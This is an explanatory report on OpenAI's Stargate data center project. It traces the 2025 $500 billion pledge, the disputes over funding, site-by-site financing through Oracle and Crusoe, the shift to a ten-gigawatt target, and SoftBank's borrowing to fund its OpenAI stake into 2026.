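# The $500 billion Stargate pledge: what was announced and what has been built

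## The January 2025 announcement and the dispute over the money

Stargate LLC is a joint venture of four companies whose stated purpose is to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, joined by executives from three of the four companies. The companies pledged $500 billion over four years, with work on the first $100 billion to start immediately. OpenAI and Microsoft had used the name Stargate in 2024 for a planned $100 billion supercomputer.

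The four backers are OpenAI; SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that Masayoshi Son runs; Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company that Larry Ellison chairs; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund that invests in AI. OpenAI and SoftBank put the pledge in writing in a short joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility" and named Son as chairman. A separate list of technology partners added Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and Arm, a chip designer that SoftBank controls. Being on that list did not commit a company to provide money. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing infrastructure since 2019, as Axios explained in *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). It now kept only a right of first refusal, the right to offer OpenAI new capacity before a rival can.

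OpenAI later used the Stargate name for more than the joint venture. A Stargate site is any data center campus that OpenAI counts under that name, whether or not the joint venture pays for it. The difference is large because by February 2026 the joint venture had hired no staff and developed no data centers, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and that they would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately." A company can give up an intention without breaking a contract. The second statement set a date only for the start of spending, so almost any spending that week would have made it true. The companies added that they were looking at further sites "as we finalize definitive agreements." A definitive agreement is the binding contract that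 replaces a preliminary understanding. The phrase may refer only to contracts for the further sites, but the companies mentioned no finished contracts for anything else.

The speakers at the White House went further. Trump, who had no money at stake, made the strongest claim. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) described a company "that will invest $500 billion at least." Son, whose firm had to find the money, was more careful. He told Trump that the partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately, "with a goal of making $500 billion" within the president's term. Ellison gave no sum, but said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction at Abilene, Texas, and that another ten would follow.

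Trump promised "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately," while OpenAI and SoftBank wrote of "hundreds of thousands" and set no date. Neither Trump nor the companies explained how they had arrived at their figures or how many of the jobs would outlast construction. Within days, Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump’s $500 Billion AI Project ‘Stargate’ Is Designed to Benefit* reported that Stargate had so far committed to employ 57 people.

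These public statements did not bind anyone to pay. Son came closest to describing a commitment when he told Trump that the partners had come to terms the day before. "We signed to make this happen," he said, without specifying what they had signed. They may well have signed a framework agreement with real obligations, but no such terms were public, and Durán noted in *Musk bashes Trump’s $797b Stargate AI project* that the companies had not disclosed what each would contribute. Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up the supply of electricity, but no federal money.

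It is also unclear how much of the $500 billion was new. Son had visited Trump in December 2024 and promised to invest $100 billion in the United States. Trump told reporters that Stargate came "in addition to" that pledge, but Axios and Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025) reported that Stargate was part of it. Son's account fits their version better. He reminded Trump of the $100 billion, recalled that Trump had asked him for $200 billion, and said he had now come back with $500 billion. He also said that the partners would not have gone ahead had Trump lost the election, but the builders at Abilene had broken ground in June 2024, five months before the vote.

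Some reports described the pledge in firmer terms than the companies had used. AP stayed close to the original, with an initial $100 billion that "could reach five times that sum," but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the backers "have committed $100 billion for immediate deployment." By September 2025 the companies were also using firmer terms. In a joint release, SoftBank (2025), OpenAI and Oracle referred to "the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January," although the January announcement had stated only an intention and had not mentioned gigawatts.

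### Gigawatts, capital cost, equity and debt

Engineers measure the size of a large data center by the electricity it can draw, because power tends to limit how many chips it can run. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough to supply about 700,000 households according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025). The same campus can have two correct power figures, because some published figures are for IT power, which is available to the computers alone, and others are for facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses and is therefore larger. The gap is bigger between planned capacity, which is power a company has announced for a site that may still be an empty field, and operational capacity, which is power that serves installed, running computers.

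Capital cost is what a company pays to build and equip a site, including the buildings, the power equipment and the chips. Chips are the largest part. Sherwood News put the cost of building the first Stargate site, with 1.2 GW of computing power, at about $12 billion, excluding the Nvidia chips, which would cost tens of billions more. A backer's promise to "build" a data center therefore involves far more money if it includes the chips.

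The money for all this comes as equity or debt. Equity investors get a share of the ownership, with no guarantee of getting anything back. Lenders are owed repayment with interest whether or not the project does well. If the project fails, the owners lose their money before the lenders do, so lenders want to see a reasonable amount of equity in place before they lend. A small amount of equity can support much more debt, but only while lenders believe the tenant will keep paying rent.

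A figure such as $500 billion can also refer to money that a company has only announced, that someone is legally bound to pay, that the company has raised from investors or lenders, or that it has already spent. In January 2025 nearly all of the $500 billion had only been announced, with the possible exception of whatever the builders at Abilene had already spent.

### The reported $52 billion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supplied the first breakdown, though not in public. On January 22 he told some colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, as The Information, a technology news site, reported. OpenAI would in effect hold 40% of the venture, he said, which implied an equal stake for SoftBank. The Financial Times had figures for the two smaller investors, and other outlets passed them on: Gizmodo gave $7 billion for MGX, and The Decoder, in *OpenAI emerges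 as sole customer for proposed Stargate AI infrastructure project*, gave about $7 billion for Oracle. Together:

$19 billion + $19 billion + $7 billion + $7 billion = $52 billion

The four backers' $52 billion is about half of the first $100 billion and about a tenth of the full $500 billion. Lenders and outside investors would have to provide the remaining $48 billion of the first stage, and $448 billion of the whole if the four backers put in nothing further. Axios reported that SoftBank would be responsible for raising the debt in the first stage, and that the later $400 billion would come from a mix of current investors, new investors and lenders. None of the reports named a new investor or a lender for that $400 billion.

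The $52 billion total is uncertain. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, read The Information's report as giving $7 billion for Oracle and MGX combined, which lowers the total to $45 billion. The reported stakes do not settle the matter, because if $19 billion bought 40% of the company, total equity was $47.5 billion, which falls between the two totals. Oracle's share may not be equity at all, since The Decoder described it as spending on chips for Abilene, which Oracle could buy without investing in the joint venture. The Financial Times also reported a lower figure for the two lead partners, a little over $15 billion each, which would make the total about $44 billion if the other two contributed $7 billion each.

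In every version, though, the identifiable equity covered around half of the first stage and around a tenth of the total, and the backers only planned to commit it. One of the Financial Times' anonymous sources, quoted by Gizmodo, said of the partners that "they don't have the money committed." Another saw "a real intent to do this" but said that nobody had worked out the details.

### Musk's posts and the replies

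Elon Musk had started the public dispute before any of these figures came out. Within hours of the White House event, he wrote on his social network, X, "They don’t actually have the money." In a second post, he wrote, without naming a source, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority."

Musk was then a White House official in charge of the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, so he was disputing a flagship announcement of the president he worked for. He also ran xAI, a rival to OpenAI, which he had co-founded and then left in 2018 after the company turned down his offer to take control. He was suing OpenAI and Altman over the company's departure from its nonprofit principles. He had first filed a lawsuit in February 2024, withdrawn it a few months later and filed again that August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism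 of $500 billion Stargate plan*). These conflicts of interest don't make his claim false, but an unsourced figure from him deserves less trust than the same figure from a disinterested banker.

Altman answered on X the next day. "Wrong, as you surely know," he wrote, and he invited Musk to visit the first site, where work was already under way. He also suggested that what was good for the country might not suit Musk's companies. His reply was weak on the question of money. He gave no figure for what SoftBank had secured, and the construction in Abilene, Texas, showed only that someone was paying for that site. It was not obviously SoftBank, since The Decoder reported that the developer, Crusoe, had $3.4 billion from the investment firm Blue Owl.

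The White House did not give one either. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, told Fox News that Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives, and she repeated the promise of at least 100,000 jobs. But when a reporter asked Trump on January 23 whether it was true that the backers lacked the money, he replied, "I don’t know if they do," according to Mediaite's *‘Does It Bother You?’ Trump Asked Twice About Elon Musk*. He added that they were very rich people, that the government was putting up nothing, and that he hoped they had the money. He said Musk's criticism did not bother him because Musk "hates one of the people in the deal."

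At Davos, CNBC asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about Musk's allegation and whether Microsoft would invest directly in Stargate. Nadella said he was not in the details of what the partners were investing, and added, "all I know is I’m good for my $80 billion," as Pringle (2025) reported in *Satya Nadella says he’s ’good for $80 billion’*. He meant Microsoft's own data center budget for the year, which was separate from Stargate. Musk reposted the clip and agreed that Nadella had the money. The press treated the remark as a put-down, and perhaps it was one, but it is very weak evidence for or against Musk's allegation.

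That week, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, published *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025). The firm judged that Musk and Altman were "both right to some extent," since SoftBank had nowhere near the money the project required, but construction in Texas was real. It considered only the first phase certain, and that phase was just a portion of the $100 billion. It was also skeptical of the headline figure, which it said somebody was counting "in an interesting way to say the least."

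### Two claims in one accusation

Musk's posts conflate two claims, and the evidence for each is quite different. He stated outright that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion at the time. Most readers took "They don't actually have the money" as a much larger claim, that the backers could never raise the money and the pledge was therefore empty.

Whether Musk's first claim was true depends on what "secured" means. If it means cash, he was wrong, since SoftBank had 3.8 trillion yen (about $25 billion) in cash and equivalents at the end of September 2024, according to Bloomberg. If it means money that SoftBank had set aside or contractually promised to Stargate, he may well have been right. The Financial Times' sources supported him on this reading, and neither Altman nor the White House gave a competing figure. The second reading is more natural, since a company also needs its cash for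 other things. But the $10 billion figure rested on Musk's word alone, and the public evidence shows at most that it was plausible.

The larger claim was a forecast, and Musk gave no evidence for it. The backers did not have $500 billion, or even $100 billion, in cash, but hardly anyone who builds on this scale does. Bloomberg reported that SoftBank lacked the cash to deliver on Son's pledge, and then described how it might raise the money. SoftBank owned about 90% of Arm, whose market value was about $160 billion, so its stake was worth some $144 billion on paper, more than seven times its reported $19 billion share of Stargate. It could sell some of those shares or borrow against them. Son had also raised large sums from outsiders before, for his $100 billion Vision Fund. And SoftBank was considering project finance, in which lenders advance money against the future income of a particular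 project, such as the rent on a data center. It hoped this would turn tens of billions of dollars into hundreds of billions. Bloomberg noted that buyers of SoftBank's bonds might demand higher interest as a result.

OpenAI's finances were a better reason for doubt than the one Musk chose. The company had promised $19 billion, as much as SoftBank, but was far less able to pay. It had raised around $20 billion in its whole history, some of that in cloud credits, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, and it was thought to be losing money. It would probably have to sell more equity or borrow to pay its share. OpenAI was also to be the data centers' only customer, so Stargate's lenders would be relying on the same unprofitable company as part-owner and tenant, a serious problem for any plan funded mostly by debt.

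In January 2025 nobody could show whether the backers would raise the money, and only later fundraising by SoftBank and its partners could settle the dispute. Musk held the same view in July 2025. After a report that the venture had cut its near-term plans to one smaller data center in Ohio, a user on X reposted his original line, and Musk replied, "They simply don't." The accounts by Benzinga and Asianet Newsable include no new figure from him. By then his own company was building a very large data center in Memphis.

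## From one Texas site to a ten-gigawatt plan, 2025

The first Stargate site, which Altman invited Musk to visit, was a project that other companies had started and paid for. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI, began construction at Abilene in June 2024. By that October it had partners, funding and a tenant for the first two buildings. OpenAI and its backers put the Stargate name on the site afterwards.

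### The chain of firms at Abilene

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and, as master developer of the campus, brings in electricity for the companies that build there. In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, wrote that Lancium had built a 200 MW substation and was working on a 1 GW one. Lancium leases part of the campus to Crusoe. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the buildings but not the land, though some reports name them as owners of the site. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm that represented Crusoe, negotiated what it called "a complex ground lease" for the plot.

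Crusoe designs and constructs the buildings, and shares their cost with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investment firm. In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion partnership to fund two buildings totaling 206 MW. In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) put the partnership at $15 billion, for eight buildings and 1.2 GW. By Crusoe's dates, two buildings were under construction when Ellison said at the White House that ten were. Work on the other six began in March 2025.

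The partnership that owns the buildings, not OpenAI, borrowed most of the $15 billion. JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion for the first two buildings in January 2025 (Coen, *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*, 2025). In May it led a group of lenders that provided $7.1 billion for the rest (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*, 2025). The Financial Times, cited in DBTA's *Oracle Makes 40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*, gave slightly different figures of $9.6 billion in two loans and about $5 billion in cash from the owners. By either count, debt covers nearly two-thirds of the cost.

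Oracle rents the buildings for 15 years and fills them with chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use the computers. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI* cites a Financial Times report that Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for some $40 billion. Raffetto described an earlier plan in a construction trade publication, under which Oracle would have sublet the site to Microsoft, which would have served OpenAI.

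Stargate LLC, the joint venture, is not part of this chain. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* noted that the venture was "not financially involved," and in May 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had yet to commit money to any data center. Two of its founders, Oracle and OpenAI, are involved at Abilene separately from the venture, but SoftBank, the founder with "financial responsibility," has no role there.

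### The joint venture in mid-2025

In March, Ellison told investors that Oracle had not signed any Stargate contracts, though he expected a large one "fairly soon," according to Data Center Dynamics. In June, Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said that Stargate "is still in formation," according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July that, six months after the announcement, the joint venture had not completed a single data center deal and now hoped to build one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about where to build. One issue, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, was how many data centers to put on sites linked to SB Energy, an energy developer backed by SoftBank. The companies responded in a joint statement that they were "moving at hyperscale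 and speed" in several states.

SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, undercut that statement two weeks later. At an earnings briefing on August 7, he said that "time is needed to form a consensus" among the partners, and that SoftBank expected to begin "concrete" negotiations for its first site soon. Bloomberg's story, which TelecomLive reprinted as *SoftBank concedes Stargate Project with OpenAI needs more time*, added that the venture had yet to begin raising funds or building. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but Catz and Goto spoke on the record and had good reason to make the project sound healthy, so the joint venture had almost certainly done next to nothing by August.

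This does not settle the argument with Musk, who had said that the backers lacked the money, because the joint venture had not yet tried to raise it from lenders and investors. OpenAI's attempt to build its own data centers was a better test. Lenders turned it down because it was losing heavily and its business was unproven, according to reporting by The Information summarized in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately. The Information (2026) reported a running joke in the industry that Stargate had been more a "vibe" than a master plan.

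### The Oracle agreement

On July 22, OpenAI announced its largest deal of that summer, under which Oracle would develop another 4.5 GW of US capacity with it (*Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*, 2025). OpenAI told Bloomberg that SoftBank was not financing any of this, according to a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. As in Abilene, Oracle borrows the money and leases the capacity to OpenAI, according to Sherwood News. The Information reported that the two companies share the extra cost if a site runs late or over budget.

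In July the Journal reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year. In September it reported a contract worth $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027 (The Decoder, *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the deal and that the sum far exceeded OpenAI's revenue. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $60 billion a year, about twice the July figure. The difference may be because payments rise as Oracle opens more buildings, or because the terms changed over the summer.

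The $300 billion is under contract, which makes it firmer than the intention announced in January. But the contract is to buy a service, not to invest in a data center. Oracle has to find the money for chips and buildings first. OpenAI pays later, as it uses the computers, and its payments must also cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit.

Abilene gives a rough idea of the difference. Its buildings cost about $15 billion and its chips about $40 billion, which comes to about $46 billion per gigawatt for the 1.2 GW site. At that rate, the capital cost of 4.5 GW would be a little over $200 billion. This estimate is crude because later chips will have different prices and the owners of the buildings recover their money over a longer lease. Still, adding OpenAI's $300 billion to what Oracle and its landlords spend on construction would count much of the same money twice.

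The January pledge ran for four years, to early 2029, so only about two years of the Oracle contract fall within it. Most of the construction would have to come earlier, which helps meet the pledge, but only if Oracle can finance it. Oracle's accounts record such a deal as a "remaining performance obligation," which Fortune (2025) defined as the value of signed contracts for services that Oracle has yet to deliver. Oracle reported $317 billion of new contracts in the quarter ending August 2025, and the Journal attributed most of that to OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, much of this backlog would never become revenue.

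### How the name widened

In January, OpenAI and SoftBank called Stargate "a new company." In July, OpenAI called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI chips. With that change, a contract between OpenAI and Oracle could count toward a pledge that four companies had made through a joint venture. "With this deal, we expect we will exceed the $500 billion commitment," Altman wrote in a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). The Journal reported that OpenAI was using the name for projects without SoftBank, even though SoftBank held the trademark.

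The wider use has some justification. The January announcement described the buildout as "currently underway, starting in Texas," which can only have meant Abilene, so the companies were counting a site outside the joint venture from the first day. And if the point of the pledge was to get data centers built for OpenAI, it hardly matters which company signs the lease. But the companies had also made SoftBank responsible for the financing, and Oracle's borrowing does not fulfil that part of the pledge.

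The Stargate name was also used for projects abroad, starting in May 2025 with Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster on a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati AI company G42 is to build. Projects in Norway and the United Kingdom followed. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy for a site of up to 500 MW in Argentine Patagonia, at a cost of up to $25 billion, but the project had gone no further by May 2026. OpenAI also paused the British project because of energy costs and dropped the Norwegian site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. None of these projects counts toward the $500 billion, because the companies promised to build in the United States, though foreign money that pays for American data centers would count.

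### The five sites of September 2025

On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank took reporters to Abilene and announced five more sites. The companies had chosen the sites from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states. Oracle would develop three, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location that OpenAI (2025) later identified as Wisconsin. The other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, were SoftBank's.

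OpenAI did not give a capacity for each site. It said that Oracle's three, together with a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene, could deliver over 5.5 GW, and that SoftBank's two could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate for every site. The table uses its estimates of facility power as of April 2026 and adds Abilene and a site in Saline Township, Michigan, that was not among the five announced in September.

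| Stargate site | Developer | Owner of the computers | Planned facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW |
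| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW |

The joint venture is missing from this table as well. Under a compromise reported by The Information, SB Energy will own the Milam County data center, and OpenAI will sign a long-term lease and control the design. OpenAI and SoftBank also agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy, according to W.Media's *OpenAI partners with SB Energy to build large-scale AI data center infrastructure* (2026).

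OpenAI said that planned capacity totaled nearly 7 GW and that investment would exceed $400 billion within three years. The power figure is hard to reproduce. The 5.5 GW and the 1.5 GW already add up to 7 GW, but OpenAI said its total also included Abilene and the CoreWeave projects. OpenAI may have mixed IT power with facility power. Vantage, for example, lists Shackelford County at 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility. Axios reported 800 MW for Abilene in July, while Crusoe lists 1.2 GW. If Abilene is 0.8 GW, adding Oracle's 4.5 GW and SoftBank's 1.5 GW gives 6.8 GW, which would fit "nearly 7" but leaves no room for CoreWeave.

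The $400 billion is even harder to check because OpenAI published no breakdown. In the same announcement, it valued its partnership with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years. If the $400 billion includes all of that, OpenAI counted payments due over five years as part of a three-year investment.

OpenAI disclosed somewhat more about jobs than the companies had in January. It expected over 25,000 onsite jobs at Oracle's three sites and the Abilene expansion, but did not say how many would be permanent. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, cited a county presentation with a forecast of 2,500 construction jobs over three years and 800 permanent jobs at Doña Ana.

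OpenAI later gave up the Abilene expansion, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site instead. By April 2026, Epoch AI put the seven sites, including Michigan, at over 9 GW, all of it planned capacity except for part of Abilene.

### The ten-gigawatt target

In September, OpenAI said it was on course to secure all 10 GW by the end of 2025. It said it had set that target in January, although the January announcement did not include a figure in gigawatts. In mid-July, Altman said at a SoftBank event that OpenAI and SoftBank had an initial goal of building 10 GW together. About a week later, OpenAI presented 10 GW as part of the White House commitment and counted Oracle's capacity toward it.

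It is not clear how OpenAI arrived at ten gigawatts. The company had equated $100 billion with roughly 5 GW, according to the Journal's July article, which climateerinvest (2025) reposted in part in *SoftBank and OpenAI’s $500 Billion AI Project Struggles to Get Off Ground*. At that rate, $500 billion would pay for 25 GW. Ten gigawatts for $500 billion is $50 billion per gigawatt, close to the $46 billion at Abilene with chips included. Perhaps the estimate of $20 billion per gigawatt left out most of the chips.

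The day before the Abilene event, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure and provide systems drawing up to 10 GW. This was separate from Stargate's own 10 GW target. Altman told reporters that the deal would let OpenAI "pay as we go" for chips, Goldman reported. A letter of intent is not a binding purchase, and by February 2026 the deal was no longer going ahead in its original form, according to The Decoder.

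OpenAI missed its end-of-2025 deadline. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* said the company was "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW in planned capacity and gave the deadline as 2029. On April 29, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company had passed the target, adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. That implies a total of around 7 GW at the end of January, about what OpenAI had claimed in September. OpenAI called itself ahead of schedule, which is true of the 2029 deadline, but it was four months late by the deadline it had set in September.

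OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 GW, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), which described Stargate as by then a "catchall brand" for all of the company's data center plans. The Decoder reported that two of the last three gigawatts came from Amazon. Amazon was neither a founder of the joint venture nor among the technology partners listed in January 2025. The commitment had also changed. In January 2025 the companies intended to "invest $500 billion." In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had committed to "securing 10GW of AI infrastructure" and did not mention the $500 billion.

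## How SoftBank has financed its part, 2025 to 2026

SoftBank has financed OpenAI's expansion by buying shares in OpenAI, which can spend the proceeds on salaries, research or anything else, and by paying for data centers and power equipment through its own companies. It had spent $64.6 billion on the shares by October 2026 and about $9.5 billion on power equipment by the end of September.

Neither sum went into Stargate LLC, the joint venture to which SoftBank had reportedly planned to contribute $19 billion. In all its releases about its OpenAI investments, SoftBank names OpenAI as the recipient and mentions no payment to the venture. The venture still had no staff or data centers in February 2026, so it would have had little use for the money. SoftBank may have contributed a small amount without announcing it, but there is no sign of anything close to $19 billion.

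The share purchases are separate from Stargate funding, although SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) cited the Stargate Project as a reason for them. Some of the cash has presumably reached Stargate sites through OpenAI's payments to Oracle, so adding SoftBank's $64.6 billion to Oracle's own spending would count some of the money twice.

### The stake in OpenAI

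SoftBank had invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI by March 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, with up to $10 billion of that to come from other investors. Half of the $40 billion depended on OpenAI restructuring its for-profit arm by about the end of the year, which it did in October. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors put in $11 billion.

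Those two payments and the earlier $2.2 billion come to $32.2 billion. SoftBank gives its total before the 2026 payments as $34.6 billion, so it must have bought another $2.4 billion of shares outside the March agreement. In February 2026 it agreed to invest a further $30 billion in three equal installments, as set out in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026):

$34.6 billion + $30 billion = $64.6 billion

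SoftBank made the last payment on October 1 and now owns about 13% of OpenAI.

SoftBank's $30 billion investment in 2026 bought a much smaller share of OpenAI than its $30 billion investment in 2025, because OpenAI's agreed value before the new money had risen from $260 billion to $730 billion. Investors promised $122 billion in the 2026 round, which brought the valuation to $852 billion, according to a Reuters report in Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). At that price, SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI. The round's new shares diluted its existing stake from 11% to about 9.4%, for a total of roughly 13%.

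At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, SoftBank's 13% stake is worth about $111 billion, an unrealized gain of $46 billion over what SoftBank paid. The main investors in the funding round that set this valuation were Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank itself. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips to OpenAI, and SoftBank already owned about a tenth of the company, so the round's price is a weaker guide to OpenAI's value than a stock market price would be.

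### Loans, bonds and asset sales

SoftBank raised the money from the sources below. Adding the amounts together would count some of the borrowing twice, because SoftBank took out some of the later loans to replace an earlier one.

| Date | Source of cash | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Planned loans from Mizuho and other banks | Up to $10 billion, less the co-investors' share | Not disclosed in the announcement |
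| October 2025 | Sale of its entire Nvidia stake | $5.83 billion | Nothing to repay |
| October to December 2025 | Sale of T-Mobile shares | Over $3.5 billion | Nothing to repay |
| March 2026 | Bridge loan from five banks | $40 billion available, $30 billion drawn | No collateral; due March 2027 |
| By September 2026 | Margin loan | $10 billion | OpenAI shares as collateral |
| September 2026 | Loan from about 20 banks | $11.87 billion | Two years |
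| September 2026 | Yen bonds for retail investors | $6.3 billion | Not reported |
| September 2026 | Dollar and euro bonds | $11.1 billion | 3.5 to 7.5 years; 7.125% to 9.75% interest |

SoftBank's own share of the April 2025 payment was $7.5 billion, so it needed to borrow at most that much. It paid December's $22.5 billion installment by selling shares and borrowing. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reported the sale of the Nvidia shares and the plan to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI. Narioka and Brown's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet* (February 2026) reported the sale of the T-Mobile shares and $27 billion of new debt, including debt at subsidiaries. The two share sales would have covered only about two-fifths of the installment even if SoftBank had spent all the proceeds on OpenAI.

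In 2026 SoftBank relied on debt for all three installments of its OpenAI investment. It took out a bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company uses until it can arrange longer-term funds. The lenders were JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank drew $10 billion for the April installment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and another $10 billion for July's. It drew a further $10 billion, which the terms allowed it to use for something other than an OpenAI installment.

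By September SoftBank still owed $25.9 billion on its bridge loans and planned to repay it all on September 15, six months early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). SoftBank did not name the source of the cash, but the margin loan, the two-year loan and the retail bonds together came to about $28 billion. The dollar and euro bonds then paid for the October installment, and SoftBank canceled the rest of the bridge facility, the Chinese business site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

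After the refinancing, SoftBank no longer risks having to find tens of billions of dollars by March 2027, but it still owes the debt. The new bonds are expensive because they are high-yield, or "junk", bonds, which pay more because rating agencies see a greater risk of default. Newtalk新聞 called the sale the largest ever of its kind by a company. At the rates in KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push* (2026), a Reuters report, interest on the bonds comes to about $1 billion a year. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends while it is losing so much money, so SoftBank has to find the interest elsewhere.

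Of SoftBank's borrowing, the margin loan is the most directly tied to OpenAI. A margin loan is secured by shares, and the lender can usually demand more collateral or early repayment if their value falls. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a lender would find them hard to value and sell. SoftBank cut its target for the loan from $10 billion to $6 billion in May 2026, according to 每经网, but by September Bloomberg put the loan at $10 billion. The Bloomberg story, carried by Business Standard as *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), also reported that Altman had ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026. A listing would have made it easier for SoftBank to turn its stake into cash. SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 13% that Monday.

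SoftBank's debts were growing before it drew on the bridge loan. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), which covers the year to March 31, puts interest-bearing debt at 24.7 trillion yen ($154 billion), up from 18.0 trillion a year earlier. Finance costs rose by a third to 772 billion yen ($4.8 billion). These figures include subsidiaries, some of which borrow for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. The group held 5.4 trillion yen ($33.5 billion) in cash.

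The company's defense is a policy to keep net debt, on its own adjusted measure, below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and 35% in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to repay two years of maturing bonds. But the ratio of debt to holdings can rise without any new borrowing if the holdings lose value. A company with $20 billion of net debt and $100 billion of holdings has a ratio of 20%. If the holdings fall to $70 billion, the ratio rises to 29%.

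OpenAI makes up a large part of those holdings. At the $730 billion valuation, SoftBank's 11% stake in March 2026 was worth about $80 billion, more than half of the $147 billion in its Vision Funds. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) attributed the jump in profit for January to March to OpenAI's rising valuation and described a "growing reliance" on the company. The Japan Credit Rating Agency had reached a similar view by March 2 and said in *SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI* (2026) that it would watch OpenAI's business closely.

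### The Pike County campus

SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that will own the Milam County data center, is also developing a far larger campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Federal officials announced the project in March 2026 as a 10 GW data center with up to 10 GW of new power generation, 9.2 GW of it from natural gas, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power there. Some headlines still put the campus at 10 GW, the planned output of the power plants.

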